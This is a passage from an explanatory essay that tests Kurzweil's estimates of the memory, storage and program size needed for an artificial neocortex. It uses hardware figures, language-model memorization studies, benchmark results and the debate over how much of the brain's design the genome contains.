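### How sparse activity reduces the demand

Most neurons are silent at any given moment, and a program can save time by reading only the synapses of the neurons that fire. Suppose each of Kurzweil's 30 billion neurons fires once per second, the top of Carlsmith's range:

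30 billion pulses × 7,000 synapses × 6 bytes = 1.26 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes per second

This is a hundredth of the previous figure. About 315 of LineShine's processors could together read that fast, although holding all the data in fast memory would take more than 39,000. Much of the data could therefore stay in slower memory, and LineShine has eight times as much slower memory as fast memory. At five pulses per second, close to the average in some earlier simulations, the saving would be a factor of 20 instead of 100.

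The same saving could help a machine with Kurzweil's recognizers. If the machine had to read only 1 percent of the records in each cycle, it would read 21.6 gigabytes per second, which is within the 2012 desktop's limit. It would still need 90 times the desktop's computing speed. It would also need an index of outputs, and a computer reads scattered records more slowly than consecutive ones.

Zanichelli and colleagues expect this approach to reduce the computing power for a whole brain by a few orders of magnitude. They note that the advantage shrinks in densely connected networks with frequent pulses, because the machine must track so many events. The approach is also hard to use with detailed neuron models, whose state changes continuously between pulses.

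### Fast memory is scarce

A phone can hold 20 gigabytes because it stores them in flash memory, which keeps data without power but is slow to read. At five gigabytes per second, reading all of Kurzweil's records once would take more than four seconds. To run in real time, his machine needs faster memory, such as the stacks of chips that manufacturers place next to a processor. AI data centers need the same chips, which were in short supply in 2026.

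SK Hynix, a South Korean company, is one of the main memory manufacturers. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, told Reuters in July 2026 that the industry was heading for its worst-ever shortage (Yang and Li, *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027*). In August he told Reuters, according to TweakTown, that he saw "no clear signs" of improvement and expected the shortage to last through the end of 2030. *SK hynix CEO Noh-Jung Kwak* (Lee, 2026) reports similar remarks from a ceremony for a new SK Hynix factory in Indiana. Kwak knows the market well, but his company benefits from high prices, and he has an interest in persuading investors that they will last.

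The records of one machine of Kurzweil's size fit in a single processor's fast memory, so a shortage would do little more than raise the machine's price. A million such machines would need 21.6 petabytes of fast memory, four times what El Capitan has. If they all had the same knowledge, they could share one set of records, because a processor can read a record once and use it for many conversations at the same time. But machines that each learned from their own experience would need separate records. If each machine instead needed 1.3 petabytes, El Capitan's fast memory would hold the records of only four.

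## What language models show about storage and ability

A language model is an artificial neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It stores what it learns in parameters, which are adjustable numbers roughly comparable to synapse strengths in a brain. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can check the file's size. Nobody can measure a brain's storage this way, so language models offer the most direct test of how much ability fits into a given amount of storage.

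### How many bits a parameter can hold

The size of the file is only an upper limit on what a model has learned. To find out how much of the space training can fill, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random text. Random text has no patterns, so a model can only learn it by heart. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each sequence in the experiment had 64 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048:

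64 tokens × log<sub>2</sub> 2,048 = 704 bits per sequence

They then calculated how many bits someone with the trained model would still need to write down a sequence. A model that has learned nothing gives each token a probability of 1 in 2,048, so the sequence still takes 704 bits. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the sequence takes one bit per token, or 64 bits, so the model has memorized the other 640.

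As the dataset grew, the total amount a model memorized rose and then leveled off. Morris and colleagues took the highest value as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters memorized up to 25.1 million bits, the content of about 36,000 sequences, or 3.65 bits per parameter. The average across their models was 3.5 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, because training doesn't always find the best possible parameters.

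These parameters took up 16 bits each. When Morris and colleagues used 32 bits instead, doubling the size of the file, the average rose only to 3.83 bits per parameter, a 9 percent increase in what the model could hold.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had earlier arrived at 2 bits per parameter by training models on facts about up to 20 million invented people. Each person had a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major and an employer. The birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes 16 bits to specify, and the employer was one of 263, which takes 8 bits. The facts about one person came to about 48 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter a person takes up 24 parameters, not counting the name. Allen-Zhu and Li wrote the facts as English sentences for training, then used the models' errors to calculate the minimum amount of information the models must have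 stored.

The two studies measure storage differently. Morris and colleagues credit a model with part of a sequence even if it has learned the rest badly. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, although their models also had to learn the sentences containing them. The amount of training also differed. Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and only 1 bit after 100. Morris and colleagues trained long enough to show 36,000 sequences about 57,000 times each.

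Even similar experiments can give different estimates. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues, but had its models memorize random labels, and found only 0.78 bits per parameter. The estimate therefore depends on the task and the training as well as the model, so a range of 1 to 4 bits is safer than a single figure.

### A model with a trillion parameters

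Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is among the largest models with published parameters. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported their release on October 29. Mistral (2026) says the model has 1.05 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 1.05 terabytes, about 49 times Kurzweil's figure.

The model is a mixture of experts, made up of many small networks, only a few of which it uses at a time. It uses 52 billion of its parameters for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a mixture of 32 experts stored 1.3 times less information per parameter than an ordinary model, although it used less than a tenth of its parameters at a time.

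| Bits per parameter | Mistral Large 4 could hold | Compared with Landauer's billion bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 (Morris and colleagues) | 3.8 trillion bits, or 470 GB | 3,800 times |
| 2 (Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures) | 2.1 trillion bits, or 260 GB | 2,100 times |
| 1.5 (the same, for a mixture of experts) | 1.6 trillion bits, or 200 GB | 1,600 times |
| 1 (Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures) | 1.05 trillion bits, or 130 GB | 1,050 times |

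These are estimates of storage capacity, and the model may have learned much less. The first row also extends a result from models with at most 20 million parameters to one 50,000 times larger. Even the capacity in the last row is a thousand times what Landauer thought a person remembers, though the model has less than a hundredth as many parameters as the neocortex has synapses.

More storage capacity does not automatically make a model better. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold only about one bit for every 500 training tokens, so it has to keep what many texts have in common and drop the rest.

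They saw the change when they repeated their experiment with real text. With a small dataset, a model mostly memorized individual passages. The model's predictions of new text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a full model has to share information between examples, and that this leads it to learn general patterns. If they are right, limited storage can help a model generalize.

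### What 20 gigabytes can do

Anyone could buy 20 gigabytes of memory in 2012, but no one built an artificial neocortex, so storage of that size was clearly not enough. Kurzweil's figure could still be right, because the only thing missing may have been the right contents for that memory. The small language models of 2026 give this explanation some support.

Developers often shrink a finished model by rounding its parameters to fewer bits. At four bits each, 21.6 gigabytes hold 43 billion parameters. One of the strongest published models below that size is Qwen3.8-27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026. It has 27 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, a page from a company that tests models, ranks it first among 135 open models in its class, which covers 4 to 40 billion parameters. It scored 52 on an index of nine tests, where the median for the class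 was 9. (Artificial Analysis has since revised the index, so newer scores aren't comparable.)

凤凰网科技's *阿里开源Qwen3.8-27B，270亿参数模型编程能力超越Qwen3.7-Plus* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Alibaba's own results. They compare the model with Qwen3.6-27B, a predecessor with the same number of parameters:

| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Programming in a terminal | 63.4 | 73.0 |
| Fixing problems in real software (SWE-bench Pro) | 53.5 | 61.7 |
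| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.8 | 33.4 |

In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes running a rounded version of the model on a laptop. The file takes up 17 gigabytes, or about five bits per parameter. Alibaba's scores are presumably for the original, which needs 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the rounded version may do worse. Allen-Zhu and Li found that their models lost no knowledge when parameters were rounded to eight bits, but rounding to four bits reduced it from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. By those figures, a 21.6-gigabyte file would hold 43 billion bits of facts with eight-bit parameters but only 30 billion with four-bit parameters, even though the four-bit file would have twice as many parameters. Newer methods of rounding may lose less.

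The model also makes up for its small size by generating more tokens. In Artificial Analysis's tests, it produced 160 million tokens, nearly four times the median. When Willison asked it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, it took 21 minutes and generated 22,276 tokens of reasoning before the 3,223 tokens of the drawing.

A good desktop computer from 2012 could have held the 17-gigabyte file. At two calculations per parameter for each token, and 10 billion calculations per second, it would have taken about 38 hours to produce the pelican. Though slow, this would have been astonishing at the time. But nobody had the file then. Producing it took designs that researchers had not yet invented, a huge collection of text, and far more computing power than running the model takes.

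### How fast models are shrinking

Researchers at Tsinghua University have tried to measure how quickly the size needed for a given ability is falling. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's capability density as

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same performance ÷ parameters the model actually has

A model with 5 billion parameters that performs as well as a reference model with 10 billion has a density of 2. As *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) summarizes the result, the researchers fitted a curve to 29 open models and found that density doubled about every 3.3 months. A version that appeared in a journal in 2025 put the doubling time at 3.5 months. If the trend holds, the number of parameters needed for a fixed performance after *t* months is

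*N*(*t*) = *N*(0) × 2<sup>−*t* ÷ 3.3</sup>

Mistral Large 4 has 24 times as many parameters as Kurzweil's 21.6 gigabytes could hold at four bits each. By this formula, shrinking a model by a factor of 24 takes 4.6 halvings, or 15 months, so a model that fits in 21.6 gigabytes would match Mistral Large 4 in early 2028.

The formula cannot hold indefinitely, because after 40 halvings, or 11 years, a trillion parameters would shrink to one. It also describes scores on standard tests, which developers can raise by training models on similar questions. *Densing Law of LLMs* states that its densities are relative because nobody can yet measure a model's absolute level of ability.

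The model size needed may also shrink faster for some abilities than for others. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared about a hundred open models and found that reasoning at a given size had improved over time but recall of facts had not. We would expect this if each fact needs a roughly fixed number of bits. A better method can let a model solve more problems with the same parameters, but an obscure person's date of birth still has to be stored because it cannot be derived from other stored information.

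### The same storage, organized differently

The clearest evidence that organization matters comes from models whose performance changes while their size stays the same. Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks between its preview and the release of its parameters, which changed the parameters' values but not their number. Mistral reported that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, rose from 28 to 41 percent, and that it needed 30 percent fewer tokens.

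In the next example even the values stayed the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar computer games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by experiment. A program called a harness shows the model the state of the game, carries out its moves and determines what it can keep from earlier turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses with the same model:

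| Harness | What the model keeps | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with long histories condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

With the standard harness, the model's memory of a game depends on how well it takes notes. The other harness uses OpenAI's features for managing a model's context, the text it has available as it works, so the model can return to its own reasoning without reconstructing it from notes. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the model scored 96.7 percent with the other harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than with the standard harness at the maximum setting. In the cases that both harnesses solved, the other harness used 49 percent fewer tokens.

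The extra storage is tiny. A million tokens of text take up a few megabytes, whereas large models take up hundreds of gigabytes. The improvement came from having the right information available when it was needed.

OpenAI had already seen the effect with an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's comparison also shows an effect in the same direction.

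The model itself also matters. The Next Web notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol had used the standard harness. With that harness, Astra scores 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent, so the adapter does not account for most of the difference between the two models.

### Learning after training

Both harnesses help a model remember what happened earlier in a game. A person also remembers last week, but most language models' parameters stay fixed after training. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure this difference. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its cognitive abilities. It divides these abilities into ten areas, based on a standard theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 percent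 of the total score.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

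The questions on storing new memories are about everyday things, such as the name of a person the system met yesterday or the main conflict in a film it watched last weekend. Both models scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because a model has to learn the situation again in every conversation.

Users get around the problem by putting everything relevant into the context, or by letting the model search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long contexts require a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fail on tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated experience. A database is good for looking up facts, but in their view it doesn't replace a memory that changes how the system understands later events.

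Well-managed notes and reasoning were enough for Astra to solve the games. This gives some support to the objection that a person with a notebook also remembers more, and that only the result should matter. But the games last for hours at most, so the scores don't show how Astra would handle months of experience. The summary on Hendrycks and colleagues' website still covered only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, so it doesn't show how newer models would do.

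Other critics think the zero should count for more. Reynolds (2025) points out in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system with no long-term memory loses only ten points out of a hundred, and he doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the ordinary average with measures that do not let strong abilities make up for weak ones. One is the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores. In memory retrieval, GPT-5 scores 67 percent for fluency and 0 for avoiding false memories. The ordinary average of these scores is 33.5 percent, but their geometric mean is close to zero.

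Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a model could store its experiences in an adapter, a small set of additional parameters that go on changing after the main training. (It has no connection with ARC Prize's harness of a similar name.) *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured how much random text adapters can hold. The best reading with a model of 1.5 billion parameters was 2 bits per adapter parameter. At Landauer's two bits per second, a person keeps about 42 million bits a year, so

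42 million bits ÷ 2 bits per parameter = 21 million parameters per year

At two bytes each, that is 42 megabytes a year, or about 3 gigabytes over 70 years. A lack of storage therefore doesn't explain why a language model can't remember what happened on earlier days.

Getting the memories into the adapter is harder. On the largest dataset, the adapters for several of the smaller models scored zero. After 16,000 training steps, they had learned the general statistics of the random text but had not memorized a single sequence well enough to count. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed hundreds of exposures to each fact to fill their parameters efficiently, whereas Standing's students recognized most of their photographs after seeing each one once. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because recognizing a picture is easier than reproducing a fact, and a model can also use something it has read once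 as long as it remains in the context. But moving that information into the parameters without damaging what they already store remains difficult.

### Models with a separate memory

Several groups have designed models that divide the work of memory between different parts. In Titans, which researchers at Google presented around the start of 2025, a small network changes its own parameters while the model reads. It learns to produce a value *v* from a key *k*, much as a person learns to connect a name with a face. When its answer is far off, the input was surprising, and the network changes more. A simplified form of the rule is

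*M*<sub>new</sub> = (1 − *α*) × *M*<sub>old</sub> − *θ* × (gradient of the error)

where *M* stands for the parameters of the memory, *θ* sets how much it learns and *α* how much it forgets. The gradient is the direction in which a change of the parameters would increase the error fastest. If *α* stayed at 1 percent, half of an old trace would be gone after 69 steps, so the model also learns when to forget and when to hold on. The researchers reported that Titans could find information in texts of more than two million tokens. They tested it on long texts, which is still a different task from remembering one's experiences for years.

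Google's Nested Learning, from late 2025, extends the idea to different time scales. Parts of the network that change quickly can pick up something new at once, while parts that change slowly protect older knowledge from being overwritten. This addresses the conflict in the simple model of synapses, where a memory stored more strongly at first also disappears sooner. The published experiments used models with about a billion parameters and don't show how well the method works in much larger ones.

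The Chinese company DeepSeek took another approach with Engram in January 2026. Ordinary models use several layers of calculation to recognize a common phrase, such as a famous person's name. Engram instead looks up short sequences of tokens in a large table. DeepSeek compared a 27-billion-parameter version with a mixture-of-experts model of the same size that used the same amount of calculation. Engram scored higher on tests of knowledge, and its advantage was even larger on some tests of reasoning. This is probably because the lookup leaves the other layers free for harder calculations.

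The table can also stay in a computer's slower main memory, because the program can identify in advance which entries it will need. DeepSeek reported that a table of 100 billion parameters slowed the model by less than 3 percent. This would reduce the need for fast memory. But the table's contents are fixed after training, so Engram does not address the amnesia that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

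### A small core or broad knowledge

A model that can look things up may not need to store much knowledge. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued for a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that can reason but lacks encyclopedic knowledge. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that in twenty years a good one might need only a billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that model would be a twentieth the size of Kurzweil's machine.

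Karpathy thinks today's models are so large mainly because developers train them on the internet, much of which is rubbish, and the models use parameters to memorize it. He also sees people's poor memory as an advantage, because it forces them to look for general patterns. The core model he proposes would detect when it lacked a fact it needed and look it up.

Some of the experiments support him. Morris and colleagues found that models generalize once they can no longer memorize everything. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful facts with seven times as much junk, and the model's capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when it saw each useful fact 100 times. Marking the useful text with a special token at the start reduced the drop to a factor of two. Better training data could therefore greatly reduce the number of parameters a model needs.

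One argument for broad knowledge is that people have to know something about a subject before they can look it up. A doctor who has never heard of a rare disease won't search for it, however well she reasons. Chess masters rely on the many patterns they already know. Looking up each pattern would be too slow, and a beginner with a database of positions would not know which ones resembled the board in front of him.

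Estimates of how many parameters a model needs to store such knowledge vary widely. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit into 7 billion parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a much higher estimate from Lu and colleagues (2024), who found that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a public database, in 100 passes through it. The estimates cover different facts and assume different amounts of training.

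An artificial neocortex doesn't have to know everything in Wikidata, because no person does. At 2 bits per parameter, Landauer's billion bits would take 500 million parameters, half the size of Karpathy's core. By this arithmetic, even a very small model would have room for one person's knowledge and some reasoning. It might need more parameters for the skills and perceptual distinctions that Landauer's tests missed. An artificial neocortex could also combine a large memory with a separate part that calculates, as Engram does, where the memory improved the reasoning.

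### Whether current systems are general intelligence

Some people think the argument over what is missing has already ended. On September 6, 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived." According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. Nvidia sells the processors that such models run on, so Huang has a commercial interest in the claim. Marcus is a longtime critic of language models and has a reputation at stake.

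Those who agree with Huang can point to how much these systems do. In ARC Prize's tests, Astra solved nearly all of a set of unfamiliar games with the better harness, and it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, notes that current systems know more languages than any human and can complete programming tasks that take an expert several hours. Most people in 2012 would have called such a machine intelligent, and critics who raise the standard each time a system meets it will never be satisfied. Forrester, a consulting company, complains that Marcus raises the standard in this way. He co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* but has since turned to ten requirements from a bet he made, and Forrester thinks several of them exceed human ability.

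Those who disagree with Huang say that a system can score high on one kind of task and completely lack another ability. A person who forgot every conversation overnight would struggle in most jobs. Researchers at Google DeepMind divide AGI into levels, and Todd reports that a 2025 update of their paper places current systems at the first level, "emerging", but not yet at the second, "competent". Demis Hassabis, who leads the company, said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years.

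Much of the dispute is over the definition, which also matters for an artificial neocortex. In people, new memories of events depend on the hippocampus, which lies outside the neocortex. In 1953 surgeons removed much of Henry Molaison's hippocampus to treat his epilepsy. He could still hold a conversation, reason and use what he had learned years before, but he remembered almost nothing that happened to him afterward. A language model that retains nothing from yesterday's conversation therefore has a problem that people can have with a largely intact neocortex. But a healthy neocortex keeps learning throughout life, unlike a model with fixed parameters.

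## Whether a short description makes a mind easy to build

An artificial neocortex needs both a program that can learn and room to store what it learns. Kurzweil argues that the program could also be fairly small, because the instructions for growing a human brain fit in the genome.

### Fifty million bytes of DNA

The human genome is a sequence of about three billion letters. There are four kinds of letter, so each one takes two bits:

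3 billion letters × 2 bits = 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes

Kurzweil rounds this up to 800 million bytes. Much of the sequence is repetitive, and he estimates that lossless compression would reduce it to about 50 million bytes. He assigns half of that to the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code. In an earlier version of the argument, Kurzweil (2006) estimated 30 to 100 million bytes for the whole genome.

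One of his examples of repetition is a sequence called Alu, which he says occurs 300,000 times. It has about 300 letters, which take 75 bytes to store, so writing out every copy takes 22.5 million bytes. Storing the sequence once, along with a four-byte entry for each place it occurs, takes about 1.2 million bytes.

Real copies of Alu differ, however, because each has picked up its own mutations, and lossless compression has to record every difference. Even programs designed for DNA shrink a human genome by only about a fifth. The 50 million bytes are easier to defend by comparing species. Geneticists estimate from such comparisons that natural selection has preserved roughly 8 percent of the human genome, or 60 million bytes. Mutations in the rest seem to matter little, so a description of the brain's design could presumably leave most of it out.

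Kurzweil compares the genome with the formula for the Mandelbrot set, *z* = *z*² + *c*, to explain how so few bytes could produce a brain. A computer applies the formula repeatedly for each point *c* and colors the point according to how fast *z* grows. The formula has only a few characters, but the picture shows new detail at every magnification and could fill billions of bytes. Kurzweil thinks the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, grows in a similar way. A few tens of thousands of bytes in the genome could describe one module with four types of neurons, the rules for repeating it ten billion times and the limits on random variation. He thinks the details that matter are added later, as a child learns to walk and catch a ball.

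### What development adds

In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (2010), the biologist PZ Myers rejected the premise that the genome contains the brain's design. He described the genome as the data and development as the program. The genome, he argued, contains molecular tools and rules that determine when cells use them, but a brain takes shape only as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings.

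One of Myers's examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that plays a role in the brain. Three letters of DNA specify each amino acid, so the sequence takes 138 bytes, and Myers thought Kurzweil's method would compress it to about 12. But nobody could have worked out from the sequence that RHEB helps to regulate how cells multiply. Biologists had to alter one protein at a time and measure what happened to the others.

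Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to derive the brain's design from DNA, and that researchers would have to study brains to learn it. He used the genome only to set an upper bound on how much information a brain can contain before it interacts with its environment, in answer to people who expected a comparable program to need trillions of lines of code.

This did not satisfy Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*. If a process takes in more information as it runs, he wrote, the information it started with doesn't limit how much the result can contain. Similarly, counting the transistors in a processor doesn't measure the information in the operating systems and games that run on it.

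It helps to list everything that goes into a newborn's brain:

information in the brain ≤ genome + fertilized egg + influences from outside + chance

Interactions between cells have no term of their own. If they follow from the terms on the right, they add no information, just as repeating the Mandelbrot formula adds none. But working them out may still take an enormous amount of calculation. RHEB's effects, for example, could follow entirely from DNA and chemistry and still be too complex for any computer to calculate. Myers's comparison with a processor concerns the third term, because software comes from outside the processor.

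Chance may well be the largest source of detail in a brain's wiring. Myers describes each pyramidal neuron as unique as a snowflake, and an exact description of every branch in one brain would take far more than 50 million bytes. But identical twins have the same genome and differently wired brains, and both brains work. If many random variations work equally well, an engineer can use a random-number generator to produce them.

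In The NESS's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), the neurologist Steven Novella argued that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs light to develop, depth perception needs two working eyes, and the motor system needs to work against gravity. He also objected to treating the cortex as one module repeated many times, because each copy has its own meaningful connections to other regions and to the body. He thought Myers had been too harsh but agreed more with him than with Kurzweil.

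Novella's examples show that Kurzweil's phrase "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment" has no clear meaning, but not that the missing information is large or hard to supply. A baby's vision can develop in almost any ordinary surroundings, and cameras could give a machine much the same input. Novella's point about connections is a stronger objection if genes specify many of them individually, but the genome has little room for that.

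### What the genome can and cannot limit

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calculated how little room the human genome has for a list of the brain's connections. Picking out one of 10<sup>11</sup> neurons takes 37 bits, so a list of 10<sup>14</sup> connections takes 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, about 600,000 times as many as the genome holds. A roundworm's genome has room for such a list. The worm has 302 neurons and some 7,000 connections, which would take only about 8,000 bytes to list, and its genome holds 25 million bytes.

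The human genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain, and experience and chance must determine the rest. Zador thinks the genome's limited capacity may be useful, because rules general enough to fit in it tend to work in new situations. He also emphasizes how much animals can do without learning. A colt, for example, can walk within hours of birth. In his view, evolution has already done much of what AI researchers try to do by training.

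That seems to conflict with Kurzweil's belief that the neocortex starts out blank. The two views are partly compatible, because a colt's first steps depend heavily on its spinal cord and brainstem, and the neocortex could still learn most of what it knows.

The genome, a design of less than a gigabyte, is enough to produce human abilities when combined with an egg cell, a body and an ordinary upbringing. This rules out the claim that a mind needs a design of trillions of lines. At 25 bytes per line, a trillion lines would take 25 terabytes, or 33,000 times the size of the uncompressed genome.

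The 25-megabyte figure does not limit the memory that the finished machine needs, because a program of that size could fill any number of terabytes with what it learned. We also can't infer the length of an equivalent computer program from the 25 million bytes, because they are instructions for cells, and a computer would first need software that does what cells do. The laws of physics are short enough to write down, but simulating a growing brain from them would be hopelessly slow. A program that learned as the neocortex does without simulating any cells might be shorter or longer than 25 million bytes, but nobody has such a program to measure.

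### Why a short program can be hard to find

Merkle's proviso about knowing how to organize the hardware applies even if the missing program is tiny. A program is a string of bits, and each added bit doubles the number of possible strings. Suppose a computer could test a trillion candidates per second:

| Length of program | Number of candidates | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | A billionth of a second |
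| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1.1 seconds |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 13 days |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 38,000 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 40 billion years |

A hundred bits is about enough to store the word "architecture", yet trying every string of that length, at a trillion per second, would take nearly three times the age of the universe. For 25 million bytes, the number of candidates has 60 million digits. Each extra byte takes almost no space to store but multiplies the number of candidates by 256. A short program can therefore still be very hard to find.

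This example assumes that only one candidate works. If many do, the search is shorter:

average number of tries ≈ number of candidates ÷ number that work

If 2<sup>60</sup> of 2<sup>100</sup> candidate programs work, a blind search needs about 2<sup>40</sup> tries to find one, which takes about one second at a trillion tries per second. Nobody knows what fraction of programs would reproduce the abilities of a neocortex, so we can't estimate even roughly how long a blind search for one would take.

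Hints can shorten a search even more. A lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 tries. Training a neural network relies on similar hints, because the gradient shows which way to adjust every parameter. Developers used this method to produce the language model that Willison ran on his laptop, and at 17 gigabytes it is 680 times as long as Kurzweil's 25 million bytes. A long program can be easier to find than a short one if there is a way to tell which candidates are closer to working.

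Kurzweil does not expect engineers to search blindly. In a letter to Commentary, he wrote that trial and error is useless for most practical problems because they have too many possible solutions.

Evolution's search was also guided, since every ancestor had to function well enough to reproduce, but it was still enormous. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, estimated in 2020 that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history together performed about 10<sup>41</sup> calculations. At Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second, running one human brain for its first 30 years takes about 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. On these figures, evolution used about 10<sup>17</sup> times as much calculation to find the brain's design as one brain performs in those 30 years. Engineers can do far better than evolution by reasoning about what to try, and they can study brains that already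 work. Kurzweil and his critics disagree mainly about how much this helps.

### What Kurzweil says is missing

Kurzweil agrees that hardware is not enough. On the website of *How to Create a Mind*, he wrote that a computer can match a brain if it has enough speed and memory "as well as the right software." He thought that software would have to build its own hierarchy of patterns and would need an education to do anything useful.

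Having to educate each candidate program slows the search, because researchers can't tell a program that can learn from one that can't until both have had something to learn from. IBM's Watson, the computer that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, took weeks to read 200 million pages. If every candidate needed three weeks of reading, testing a thousand of them in turn would take 58 years. Kurzweil's speech recognition systems processed thousands of hours of recordings in an hour or two. At two hours per candidate, the same thousand tests would take less than three months, so fast hardware helps researchers find a program as well as run it.

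Kurzweil used an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel to answer people who thought software was making no progress. A production planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, an improvement by a factor of 43 million. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of 43,000.

The example shows that algorithms can improve faster than hardware. But the planners of 1988 already had a working method and an exact definition of the right answer. They were making a known program faster, whereas nobody in 2012 had even a slow program with the abilities of a neocortex.

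Since then, researchers have partly met both of Kurzweil's conditions, though not with the hierarchical Markov models he favored. Neural networks learn their own intermediate features, and developers train them on huge collections of text. But people still choose the number of layers and how they connect, and most models stop learning when training ends.

### Whether someone must understand the brain first

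Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published a skeptical essay in Technology Review in October 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. Researchers could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves did not expect any of these to succeed by 2045.

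Allen and Greaves expected a "complexity brake" to slow the first approach. In a passage Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they wrote that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they find they need. A computer has billions of identical transistors, but evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for a particular task. Allen and Greaves also argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer has to know how the parts work together.

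Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book he was criticizing. He also argued that a separate design for every circuit would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, more than the genome can hold.

This is a good answer to the claim that evolution designed every circuit separately, but it doesn't show that the brain will be easy to understand. Someone who had only a picture of the Mandelbrot set might study it for years without guessing the formula, even if they knew the formula was short.

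Repetition could make the work easier, however. Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* describes the neuroscientist Christof Koch's calculation that working out all the interactions among the 2 million neurons in a visual cortex could take about 10 million years. Koch thought the problem could become manageable if the brain is divided into modules, like an electronic circuit. For example, 1,000 parts form 499,500 pairs. If the parts belong to ten separate modules of 100, there are only 49,500 pairs within modules and 45 pairs of modules. If the modules are also identical, researchers need to study only one, and the total drops to 4,995. Kurzweil's optimism depends on the neocortex being close to this last case. If Novella is right that every copy has different connections, the number would rise again.

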